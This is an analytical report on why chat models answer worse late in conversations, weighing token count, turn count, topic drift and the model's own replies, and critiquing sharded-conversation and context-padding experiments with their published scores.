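# Separating Token Count, Turn Count and Topic Drift as Causes of Conversational Degradation

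## What a chat model reads, and why the four causes grow together

Conversational degradation is the loss of quality that chat models often show when a request comes late in a conversation instead of at the start of a new one. Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are language models trained to answer messages in a dialogue. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes people online who find that replies grow "less precise, more repetitive, and sometimes subtly wrong" as a chat goes on. One person it quotes expects three to five good replies before having to start over.

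The input to a chat model differs in at least four ways between the first message and the twentieth. It is longer, it has more turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply to it), the subject may have changed, and much of the text is now the model's own writing. Any of these could make the model's replies worse, and the remedy depends on which one does. If length is the cause, cutting any text will help. If the model's earlier replies are the cause, they should be removed, but the user's messages can stay. If the change of subject is the cause, a long chat is harmless as long as it stays on one subject, while even a short chat can cause problems if it covers two.

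### How a conversation becomes one input

A model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. An English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to a rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Advanced usage*.

The model keeps no memory of a chat between requests, so each time the user writes, the application sends the whole conversation again with the new message at the end. In the examples in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a first request with a two-word greeting takes 12 input tokens. The follow-up request contains the greeting, the model's one-word answer and a new question, and takes 30. The model's reply to that question is 309 tokens long, so a third request would contain about 340 tokens before the user's new message was added.

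Some services store the conversation on their own servers, so the application only has to send the newest message. This does not shorten what the model reads, and OpenAI still bills every earlier input token in the chain as input, according to its guide to conversation state.

A chat template, a small formatting program that comes with the model, joins the messages into one long sequence of tokens. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions for the application, comes first, followed by the user's messages and the model's replies in order. Role markers, which are special tokens or short runs of them, show whose text begins or ends at each boundary. Formats differ even between models tuned from the same base model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two such models, one with markers around the user's messages only and the other with a marker naming the speaker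 in front of every message. In many formats, the template also adds a last marker that opens the model's reply. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, because a chat model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens.

So a "conversation" is, from the model's side, a single document that gets longer. The part before the current request is the history.

Some services, however, shorten or drop the older history once a conversation passes a certain length, so the model no longer reads the same transcript that appears on the screen. This matters to anyone who tests a consumer app instead of the bare model. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a compacted item that carries the earlier state forward in fewer tokens and that people cannot read. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude's servers can summarize the earlier parts of a conversation, and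 chat apps such as claude.ai can drop the oldest text first.

Text can also enter the history without appearing on the screen. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic keeps that reasoning in the history by default on its newer models and removes it on older ones. The same visible chat can therefore have a much longer history for one model than for another, with all of the extra text written by the model itself.

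### The four candidates

Total tokens means the length of the input when the model begins its reply. The safe way to measure it is to count the tokens the model receives rather than those shown in the transcript. According to *Counting tokens*, OpenAI offers an exact count because tool definitions and images add tokens that are hard to estimate locally.

Studies count turns in two ways. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about a million logged ChatGPT conversations, counts a user message and its reply together as one turn, as this report does. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts each message separately, so its median conversation of 8 turns has 4 turns in the sense used here.

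Topical distance is how far the subject or task of the history is from that of the current request. It is the hardest of the four causes to measure. One option is to classify messages. Sinha, Steck and Ostuni (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, separate users who refine a request from users who pivot to a new topic, and Jin and colleagues use five labels, including "completely new request" and an extension of the prior task. Dependence, which is whether a message needs the history at all, has to be measured separately. Huang and colleagues judged 36.4% of the later user messages in their logged chats to be answerable from the message alone, but many of those messages may stay on the subject. For example, a request for a second, unrelated sorting function is self-contained but still about code.

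Own replies are the part of the history that the tested model wrote itself. Text in the slot that the template marks as the model's may not qualify, because developers can fill that slot by hand, as Anthropic points out, or with another model's text.

Three of the four meet in one piece of bookkeeping. For a plain text chat without tools,

total tokens = system prompt + sum over turns of (user tokens + reply tokens + marker tokens)

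If a user writes 50 tokens a turn and the model answers with 350, ten turns make a history of 4,000 tokens, excluding the system prompt and the markers. The model wrote 3,500 of them. After five turns the history is 2,000 tokens, 1,750 of them the model's, and after twenty it is 8,000, with 7,000 from the model. Any one of the number of turns, the total number of tokens and the number the model wrote therefore determines the other two.

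The markers add few tokens here. OpenAI publishes a counting function for one of its older models that adds 4 tokens for each message and 2 to open the reply. The per-message tokens come to 80 over ten finished turns, or 2% of the text. Their share would be larger if the turns were very short.

The example is not far from real use. In the logs that Zhao and colleagues compare, the mean user message and mean reply are 94 and 348 tokens in ShareGPT, 70 and 216 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 296 and 441 in WildChat. Going by these means, the model writes 79%, 76% and 60% of the text. Those chats were with models from 2023 and 2024. Jin and colleagues had 1,058 people chat with one of 20 more recent models, and found a median user message of 13 tokens and a median reply of 561.

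Topical distance does not appear in the identity, but it tends to rise with the others because each turn is another chance to change the subject. In the *ThoughtTrace* chats, 12.5% of user messages were completely new requests. A quarter of all user messages opened a conversation, so the rate among later messages was about one in six. At a constant rate of one in six, a three-turn chat would contain at least one new request 31% of the time, and a ten-turn chat 81%. The 81% figure is probably too high, because Jin and colleagues also found that users increasingly extend the existing task as a chat proceeds, but longer chats are still more likely to include a new request.

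### Why chat logs cannot separate them

Suppose an analyst has thousands of logged chats with a quality score for each reply, and finds that scores drop by one point per turn. In the 50/350 example, that is also one point per 400 tokens of history, and one point per 350 tokens of the model's own text. All three descriptions fit the data equally well, as does any mixture of them, and more chats of the same kind would not show which is right.

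Real chats are less regular, so the correlation is below 1 and a regression will at least return an answer. The question is how good the answer is. Statisticians use the variance inflation factor, which says how much the variance of an estimated effect grows because two candidate causes move together. With a correlation of r between them, it is

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

At r = 0.95 this gives 1 / (1 − 0.9025), or about 10. The analyst needs roughly ten times as many chats for the same precision as with unrelated causes. At r = 0.99 the factor is about 50, and at r = 1 it is infinite, which is the case of the invented user above. (With more than two causes, r² becomes the share of one cause's variation that all the others together predict.)

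Whether 0.95 is a fair guess for the correlation between turns and tokens depends on how much turns vary in size. If a log contains histories of every length from 1 to 15 turns equally often, and turn sizes vary independently with a standard deviation of half their mean, the correlation is 0.95. If the standard deviation equals the mean, which is about what Zhao and colleagues report for replies in WildChat, the correlation falls to 0.84 and the factor to 3.3. Jin and colleagues also found that reply lengths were very uneven and depended only weakly on how far the chat had got. Collinearity, the statistical term for causes moving together, is therefore a nuisance, but a large enough log could overcome it.

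Chats that break the pattern are a worse problem, because the reasons they break it also affect the score. Logged inputs in *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) grow with each message, as the identity requires, but some chats reach the model's limit of 8,192 tokens with the first message, possibly because the user asked for a summary or a code analysis. A regression that uses these chats to separate the effects of tokens and turns would then be comparing different tasks, such as document summaries and small talk. The number of turns also varies with the task. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), learning, advice and ideation are associated with longer chats than tasks that need a single output.

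Bad replies may also lengthen a chat, because some users come back to correct a wrong answer. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M average 2 turns, but those in which users comment on a reply average 5.5. Part of that gap exists because nobody can comment before the second turn. Still, logs could show poor quality in long chats even if length did no harm. Other users give up on a failing chat at once, which would hide some of the real harm. We can't tell from the logs which behavior is more common. Data on long chats is also limited, since only 3.7% of WildChat conversations go beyond 10 turns.

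Benchmarks with a fixed list of tasks avoid the problem of only some users staying in the chat, but the four causes still grow together. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of front-end web programming through conversation, models such as Claude 4 Sonnet pass many checks in early turns and far fewer in later ones. The paper classifies this as long-context degradation. The context does grow, easily past 100,000 tokens, but so do the number of turns and the amount of the model's own code. Limiting the context improved Claude 4 Sonnet's results, which fits the paper's explanation, but a limit also removes earlier turns and replies. Even with the limit, every multi-turn version stayed well below the single-turn one. Anthropic likewise attributes falling accuracy and recall to growing token counts, and calls the effect "context rot". Token count may well be the cause, but a decline in performance over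 a conversation cannot establish that.

### What counts as a cause, and how to score it

Here, calling something a cause means that changing it alone, with the same final request, changes the model's score. Experimenters can test this directly with a chat model, but not with a human conversation, because the model's history is only a list of messages that they send. They can lengthen the history, cut it, or change the model's earlier replies, and then ask the same question again.

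The identity limits how well an experiment can isolate one cause. Doubling the turns from ten to twenty while holding the history at 4,000 tokens halves the average turn from 400 tokens to 200. If the model keeps its share of the text, its replies shrink from 350 tokens to 175. A drop in score could then come from the extra turns or from the shorter messages. A confound is something that changes along with the cause under study and could produce the same result, and with these four causes there is nearly always one. The practical questions about any experiment are which confound remains and whether another experiment, or a design that combines several causes in one test, can rule it out.

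The score needs some care too. Chat models pick their words partly at random, so the same input gives a better answer on one run and a worse one on the next. A single run before the change and a single run after it prove very little. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a study that reveals one task piece by piece over several turns, ran each task ten times per condition and summarized the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three numbers. For N runs with scores S₁ to S_N:

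average performance = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability is the difference in score between a good run and a bad one. The experimenter computes both for each task, then averages them over tasks.

The average alone can hide what went wrong. Here are invented scores for one task, ten runs in each row, sorted from best to worst:

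| Condition | Scores of the ten runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh request | 95, 95, 92, 91, 90, 90, 89, 88, 85, 85 | 90 | 95 | 10 |
| Late request, case A | 65, 65, 62, 61, 60, 60, 59, 58, 55, 55 | 60 | 65 | 10 |
| Late request, case B | 95, 95, 90, 85, 75, 60, 40, 30, 15, 15 | 60 | 95 | 80 |

The average falls from 90 to 60 in both late cases. In case A, every run scores 30 points lower, so running the model again would gain almost nothing. In case B, the model can still do the task as well as before but often fails to, so a user who tried a few times and could recognize a good answer would lose very little.

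The split is useful for sorting causes because different causes might well produce different patterns across runs. If a long history makes a needed fact hard to find, every run should get worse, roughly as in case A. If the model builds on its own earlier guesses, the result should depend on how good the guess was in that run, which looks more like case B. These are only expectations, and a long input could also make the model miss the fact in only some runs.

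When a task has only right and wrong answers, each run scores 100 or 0, which makes the percentiles crude. A task that the model solves in five of ten runs and one that it solves in eight both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, although their averages differ. Unreliability also depends on what the experimenter repeats. If the experimenter reruns the whole conversation each time, the earlier replies vary between runs and add to the spread. If the experimenter keeps the history fixed and regenerates only the last reply, that source of spread is gone, and the same model can look much steadier on the same task.

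## Revealing one task over several turns

People often leave something out of a first message. In a study that Laban and Hayashi cite, participants asked to give a chatbot a set task stated all of it only 34% of the time. Laban and Hayashi based an experiment on this habit, giving models the same task either all at once or in pieces over several turns. They call the second version a sharded conversation and each piece a shard. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026) reports that their paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Several later studies reuse the paper's tasks.

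### From an instruction to a conversation

One of the tasks is a school word problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. Eight melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs 5 hours. The sharded version has five pieces, which amount to this:

1. When will Jay be ready for his snowball fight?
2. His opponent is his sister.
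3. His hourly output is 20 snowballs.
4. He needs 60 of them.
5. Every quarter of an hour, two melt.

The first shard always gives the goal, and the others can come in any order. Together, the shards must contain everything in the original that matters for the answer.

GPT-4o drafted the shards by cutting each instruction into small units of information and rewording them as messages a user might type. The researchers dropped any instruction with fewer than three units. They then ran ten trials with the original instruction, ten with all the shards in one message, and ten with those shards shuffled in one message. They kept an instruction only if both sharded versions scored at least 80% of the original's score. Two of the researchers then reviewed every remaining instruction by hand.

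GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best, and rewords it, revealing at most one per message. The tested model gets some background, such as a database's layout, but isn't told that the task will arrive in pieces. It can ask a question, discuss the problem or answer. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out, and is scored on its best attempt, which if anything favors the sharded version.

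The six tasks are writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing calls to software tools, solving school math problems, captioning tables, and summarizing about 20 documents with citations. Answers to the first four are either right or wrong, while captions and summaries can earn partial credit. Laban and Hayashi prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each task and tested 15 models. With ten runs each, they produced more than 200,000 conversations.

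### Five ways to deliver the same facts

The study has five conditions. For the snowball problem they look like this, if every user message reveals a shard and no early answer ends the conversation:

| Condition | User messages | Model replies before the last answer | What the last user message contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 1 | 0 | The original instruction |
| CONCAT | 1 | 0 | All five shards as a list |
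| SHARDED | 5 | 4 | The fifth shard |
| RECAP | 6 | 5 | All five shards as a list |
| SNOWBALL | 5 | 4 | The first four shards again, then the fifth |

CONCAT differs from FULL only in wording and layout. The rewording could have lost a fact, in which case a low SHARDED score would be due to the missing fact rather than the conversation. For the same reason, *Found in Conversation* (2026), which trains models to do better on sharded tasks, uses CONCAT rather than FULL as the ceiling.

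Going from CONCAT to SHARDED keeps the facts and spreads them over several turns. The model now replies after each one.

In RECAP, the user sends another message at the end of a finished SHARDED conversation, telling the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, listing everything the user has said, and asking for another try. SNOWBALL starts a new conversation in which the user repeats all the earlier shards along with each new one.

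### How far the scores fall

CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly. The gap is small partly because the researchers had already removed instructions on which CONCAT did badly. Small models were still sensitive to the rewording. OLMo 2 13B kept 86.5% of its FULL score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept all of it.

Rewording sometimes lowers scores more than this. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) makes the same split for systems that search a document collection before they answer. With keyword search, scores fell 11.7 points from FULL to CONCAT, and with several other search methods they fell 7 to 8. Spreading the shards over turns then recovered some of the loss, because each turn gave the system another search and another chance to answer. A study that compared only FULL and SHARDED would have attributed the whole loss to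 the conversation.

In Laban and Hayashi's tasks the conversation does account for most of it. SHARDED scores were on average 39% below FULL scores. There are 88 pairings of a model with a task in the results (two models could not take inputs as long as the summaries need), and the score fell in 87 of them. The exception is Cohere's Command A, which captioned tables very slightly better in the sharded version. Strong models lost about as large a share as weak ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Averaged over the models, the published scores come to:

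| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Tool calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Math problems | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

The paper also reports a 25-point drop, from 90 to 65. A point drop is one score subtracted from the other, while the 39% comes from dividing SHARDED by FULL for each model and task and averaging the results. Even so, a fall from 90 to 65 is a loss of only 28%, so the two figures do not describe the same averages. The six FULL scores in the table average about 66 and the six SHARDED scores about 39, a drop of 26 points, or 40%. The 25-point drop is therefore about the right size, but 90 and 65 are both too high as averages across the six tasks.

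Most of the decline is in consistency. Aptitude (the score on a good run) fell by 16%, while unreliability (the gap between a good run and a bad one) rose by 112%, to about 50 points. But part of that increase comes from the setup, because every SHARDED run is a new conversation, while the ten FULL runs share one input.

The 15 models date from 2024 and 2025 and their scores are out of date, but newer models show the drop too. It was 33% when Laban reran the test on models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found gaps of 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1 on models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

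### Splitting the gap

Laban and Hayashi ran RECAP and SNOWBALL with two models, on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers. The average scores were:

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

These numbers invite a decomposition:

FULL − SHARDED = (FULL − CONCAT) + (CONCAT − RECAP) + (RECAP − SHARDED)

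GPT-4o-mini: 36.4 = 2.4 + 17.9 + 16.1

GPT-4o: 33.9 = 2.1 + 14.3 + 17.5

The first term is the performance lost to rewording. The second term compares CONCAT and RECAP, which both put every fact into the last message, but only RECAP has a conversation before it. The difference looks like the loss from having that transcript in the input. The third term compares SHARDED and RECAP, which share a transcript, but only RECAP gathers the facts into one message. That difference looks like the loss from scattering the information. On this reading, the transcript and the scattering each account for about half of the total loss.

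The arithmetic is correct, but the differences don't cleanly separate the effect of scattered information from that of the transcript. Besides gathering the facts, RECAP's extra message signals to the model that its earlier answers were wrong and gives it another attempt. If the best-attempt rule covers that turn, the recap can raise a conversation's score but never lower it. Both features probably raise the RECAP score. That would make 16.1 and 17.5 too high as estimates of the loss from scattered information, and 17.9 and 14.3 too low as estimates of the loss from the transcript.

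SNOWBALL offers a check. Its last message also contains every fact and also follows a conversation, but it has no notice of error and no added turn. With SNOWBALL in RECAP's place, the split becomes:

GPT-4o-mini: 36.4 = 2.4 + 22.6 + 11.4

GPT-4o: 33.9 = 2.1 + 25.6 + 6.2

The transcript's share of the gap goes from 42% to 76% for GPT-4o and from 49% to 62% for GPT-4o-mini. Neither version of the estimate isolates the transcript's effect, because SNOWBALL has a new transcript in which the user's repetitions may already have changed the model's early replies. The data therefore support only a wide range for the transcript's share.

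Still, both versions leave a loss of at least 14 points, even though the last message contains the whole task. GPT-4o-mini failed in 49.6% of its sharded conversations. If the recap could only turn failures into successes, it did so for 16.1 points' worth, or about a third of them. In CONCAT, which gives the same facts in one fresh message, the model solved 84.4% of the tasks. Even if those successes included every task it had solved when sharded, the other 34 points must come from the failures, so a fresh message would have solved at least 69% of them. For GPT-4o, the recap fixed 43% of the failures, against at least 78% for a fresh message. Restating the task therefore does not undo all the harm done by the earlier transcript.

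The number of tokens is probably not the only cause of the drop in SHARDED. With five shards of equal length, the user in SHARDED sends five shards' worth of text. In SNOWBALL the user sends 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, three times as much, yet the scores are 11.4 and 6.2 points higher. If extra text were the main problem, SNOWBALL should have done worse. Length could still do some harm, since repeating useful facts may help more than the added text hurts, and users' messages are usually the smaller part of a chat.

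The summary task also suggests that token count alone doesn't explain the drop in scores. The model reads the same twenty documents, about 20,000 tokens in total, in both FULL and SHARDED. SHARDED delivers two documents at a time, so the model writes nine earlier summaries before the last one. At the limit of 300 words each, these add about 3,600 tokens, or 18%. Models often exceeded the limit, so the true figure is higher. The average score fell by more than a third. In the other tasks, the whole conversation usually fits within 8,000 tokens, which is short for any of these models.

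### Answering before the task is complete

Moving from CONCAT to SHARDED adds turns, tokens and the model's own replies, so three of the four candidate causes increase together, as they do in ordinary chats. The fourth, topical distance, barely changes because every shard belongs to the same task. A large drop in performance therefore does not require a change of subject.

A fifth difference, which is not on the list of candidates, is that in SHARDED the model has to reply before it has all the facts. Suppose the melting comes last in the snowball problem. A model that answers after the fourth shard divides 60 by 20 and gets 3 hours, which is correct given what it has read. The fifth shard then makes that answer wrong, and the model has to discard it. In CONCAT the model reads about the melting before it replies, so it never has a reason to write "3 hours".

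Late disclosure is a serious confound when studying why models handle requests worse late in a chat. Someone who talks with a model for twenty turns and then asks a complete, self-contained question has not withheld anything. The SHARDED score doesn't measure how well the model handles that question, because the final turn in SHARDED contains only the last piece of a question. Splitting the task into just two pieces is enough to produce a large drop.

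In one published transcript, the user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries and gives no details. The model invents four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant, and starts calculating. The user then mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and the model adds them to its invented list. By the last two turns, it has dropped the invented pastries and correctly calculates 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but its final answer is 45,000 instead of the sum, 85,000.

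Laban and Hayashi present this as an example of early assumptions misleading a model, but the last mistake seems simpler. The model answered the newest message, which was about muffins, and overlooked the original request for a total. A recap might well have fixed it. Early guesses and scattered information can both cause errors in a single conversation, and the score does not separate their effects.

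A small test with a seventh task separates late disclosure from the other factors. Laban and Hayashi had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate 30 German documents of ten sentences each, either all at once (FULL) or with two new sentences per turn (SHARDED). SHARDED again adds turns, tokens and the model's own replies. But a new sentence rarely changes how an earlier one should be translated, so the model can finish each part as it comes. Neither model scored worse in SHARDED. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 in FULL and 42.1 in SHARDED, and GPT-4o scored 35.9 and 40.9.

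This is some of the best evidence in the paper that turns and the model's own replies do little damage by themselves, at least over five short turns. However, BLEU can miss errors that only show across a whole document. The earlier replies were also mostly good translations that the model could reuse, so the test doesn't show whether *wrong* earlier replies do harm when the model has the complete task from the start.

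### Four proposed causes

Laban and Hayashi propose four reasons why models fail, all drawn from sorting or measuring their transcripts after the fact. The reasons vary a good deal in strength.

The first is premature answers. In the Python and math tasks, conversations in which the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average. The average rises steadily with later first attempts, reaching 64.4 for those in the last fifth. The way of sorting may produce part of this large difference, because a right answer ends the conversation. If a model first answers in turn 1 and gets the answer right in turn 3, the conversation stops, and the first attempt came a third of the way through. If it never gets it right and the conversation runs to turn 6, the first attempt came a sixth of the way through. The successful conversation is placed in a later group, even though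 the model first answered in turn 1 both times. Unless the researchers measured against the number of turns a conversation could have had, some of the rise is an artifact. Problems that models tend to answer early may also be harder in other ways.

Comparing tasks gives some independent support. Models mostly attempted an answer in the first turn on database queries and tool calls, where scores fell by 52 and 39 points. They waited more often on Python and math, where scores fell by 22 and 27 points. But there are only four tasks, and they differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't settle the question.

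An experiment would have to make models wait before answering, then measure whether scores recover. The closest test in the paper added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt, telling the model that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. The average score over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2, with Python up by almost 7 points and tool calls down by 6. This shows that a hint is not enough, but it gives little evidence about what would happen if the model did wait.

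The second proposed cause is that models build on their own earlier attempts instead of starting again. The evidence is answer length. On three of the four tasks the researchers measured, the first attempt in a sharded conversation was about as long as a FULL answer, and later ones kept growing. The final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than single-turn answers. Even correct Python solutions were 27% longer, at 850 characters against 668. A difference in problems is unlikely to explain this, since the ones models still solve when sharded are probably easier and should need less code. The extra length looks like leftover text from earlier guesses. But those longer programs were correct, so their length suggests that models carry text over but doesn't yet show that this causes failure.

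The third is neglect of the middle turns. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to documents from the second and third. Documents appear in the input in turn order, so this could be a known weakness of models with long inputs and have nothing to do with turns. The first turn's documents also had the most chances to be cited in earlier summaries, from which the model could copy the citations.

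The fourth is wordiness, and its comparison is better controlled. Laban and Hayashi sorted the ten runs of the same instruction on the same model by average reply length, so the difficulty of the problem cannot explain the result. Runs with the shortest replies averaged 40.7 and those with the longest 35.6. On tool calls, however, the runs with the shortest replies did worst. The five-point gap is small next to the total drop of 26 points. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a model that is already making mistakes may write more.

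Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that guessing early is a fault in the model. Developers train models to be helpful, and users dislike a chatbot that keeps asking questions, so a provisional answer for a typical user is a sensible response to a vague request. The simulated user also rarely objects when the guess is wrong, and the model may treat this as agreement. This seems right about the first few turns. Liu and colleagues also argue that the missing information is absent from the conversation, so a better model could not fix the problem. But by the end of a sharded conversation the user has revealed everything, and the high CONCAT scores show that the shards are enough to solve the task.

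Their experiment is more informative than the argument. A second model read the transcript and rewrote it as one complete request, which the tested model then answered. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 to 73.9, compared with 86.9 for the original instruction. A plain summary of the conversation raised it only to 54.7, and a memory system that stores and looks up facts about the user raised it to 56.5. Reminding the model of facts evidently isn't enough, which agrees with the limited success of RECAP. But the rewritten request both gathers the facts and removes the transcript, including the extra turns, the extra tokens and the model's earlier guesses, so any of these changes could explain the 20-point gain.

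## Adding text around a fixed question

Padding experiments can show how a long history affects a request that is already complete, which sharded conversations cannot do because they hold back part of the task. The experimenter takes a question that the model usually answers correctly, adds other text to the same message without changing the wording of the question or its evidence, and records how far the score falls. There is only one user message, so the number of turns stays fixed and the model has no earlier replies of its own to read. The experiment is meant to test the effect of total tokens, but most padding is about something other than the question, so topical distance usually grows as well.

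The content and position of the added text both affect the score. Researchers who chose these differently have reached opposite conclusions about whether length does any harm.

### Where the padding goes

Take evidence of 100 tokens, a question of 20 tokens and padding of 30,000. There are three simple layouts:

| Layout | Tokens before the evidence | Tokens between evidence and question |
|---|---|---|
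| Evidence, padding, question | 0 | 30,000 |
| Padding, evidence, question | 30,000 | 0 |
| Half the padding, evidence, other half, question | 15,000 | 15,000 |

Each input has 30,120 tokens, so length cannot explain a difference in score between them. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) made position a standard concern when it found that models answering questions from a set of documents made less use of a document in the middle of the input than of one at the beginning or the end. Adding text on both sides of the evidence therefore moves it into a weak position while making the input longer. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) padded short reasoning problems and found that scores fell in inputs far below the models' limits.

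The position of the relevant text does not always affect scores. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) asked 18 models about a single sentence hidden at 11 depths in long documents. Scores fell as the documents grew, but the sentence's depth made no notable difference.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects from moving a whole school math problem from the end of the input to the middle. When the padding was other math problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% with the target problem at the end of 64,000 tokens and 8% with it in the middle. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90% to 4% at only 8,000 tokens. Three of the four newest models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, changed by at most 4 points at 64,000 tokens, but all four lost between 16 and 56 points when the padding problems came without solutions.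 When the padding was neutral prose, every model except Qwen2.5-7B lost almost nothing.

These losses probably occur more because the model solves the wrong problem than because it becomes worse at solving problems. Among the first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position, where other problems follow the target, matched the answer to one of the padding problems, against 22% at the end. When the researchers put a second copy of the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token input, all nine models came within 4 points of their normal end-position score. In a chat, the current request always comes last, so it already has the favorable position, but the facts it depends on may be anywhere in the conversation.

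### What the padding consists of

Experimenters have used four main kinds of padding, and each changes something besides length:

| Padding | Typical content | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Thousands of spaces | Shows the model a kind of text that is rare in training |
| Neutral filler | Essays, plays, random words | Adds another subject or style |
| Competing text | Statements that resemble or contradict the evidence | Adds candidates for the answer |
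| Masked text | Any text, hidden from the model's attention | Keeps the distance but takes away the text |

Text can compete with the answer without contradicting it. Hong and colleagues ask for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. One of their distractors is about the best tip from a college *professor*, which was to write every day. A careful reader can tell the two apart, but adding one such distractor lowered scores, and adding four lowered them further. The drop grew with the length of the input. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause (competing text) depends on another (length).

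Neutral filler can also affect scores in ways unrelated to its length. All 18 models that Hong and colleagues tested did better when the sentences of the surrounding documents were shuffled than when they were in their original order. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), a multiple-choice test of orthography, placed Korean prose, English translations, strings of symbols or numbered lists before or after the question. Some models' scores were steady across all eight combinations, but others' fell sharply, particularly with the English text. A result from one kind of padding is therefore weak evidence about the effect of length in general.

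### Whitespace and hidden text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They used four tasks: adding up three numbers from a list of 50 variables, school math problems, short Python functions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In each prompt, they put the evidence first, then padding, then the question.

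In the first version, the padding was a collection of essays. To check that the models could still find the evidence, the researchers asked them in a separate request to recite the evidence and the question exactly. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems without an error, as many as it did without padding, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%. The recitation shows that the model could find and copy the evidence when asked, but not that it could use the evidence while solving the problem. Mistral 7B scored 35.5% on math problems with 26,250 tokens of essays in the input, and 66.7% when it first recited each problem and then solved it from the recitation alone.

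Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, both small models still lost at least 7% on every task, and Llama lost 48% on adding up numbers. The researchers then moved the whitespace to the front, so that the evidence sat right next to the question. This ruled out distance between the two as a cause, but Mistral still lost up to 17% and Llama up to 20%.

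The commercial models of the time did better. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on math at 30,000 tokens and 3.1 or less on everything else, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on math. The largest loss in that test belongs to Claude, which fell from 82.2 to 14.6 on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25, so the model was probably declining to answer or answering in a form that the scoring did not accept. (The Claude results for adding numbers and for coding are also identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.)

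Masking was the final step. Attention is the operation by which a model, while processing one token, draws information from the tokens before it, giving each a weight. A mask sets the weights of chosen tokens to zero. Du and colleagues masked all of the padding, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, exactly as in the short version. The only difference was that the question now came up to 30,000 positions after the evidence. The scores fell anyway:

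| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School math | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Python functions | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

The paper describes these as losses of at least 7.9%, but the figures are percentage points of accuracy. The smallest loss, Mistral's on Python, is almost a quarter of the original score. Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone hurts performance, without any distraction and even when the model can find everything it needs.

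In the paper's results, Llama lost 19.4 points on Python with visible whitespace and 50 points with masked padding. If masking only removed a remaining distraction, the loss should have been smaller than with whitespace.

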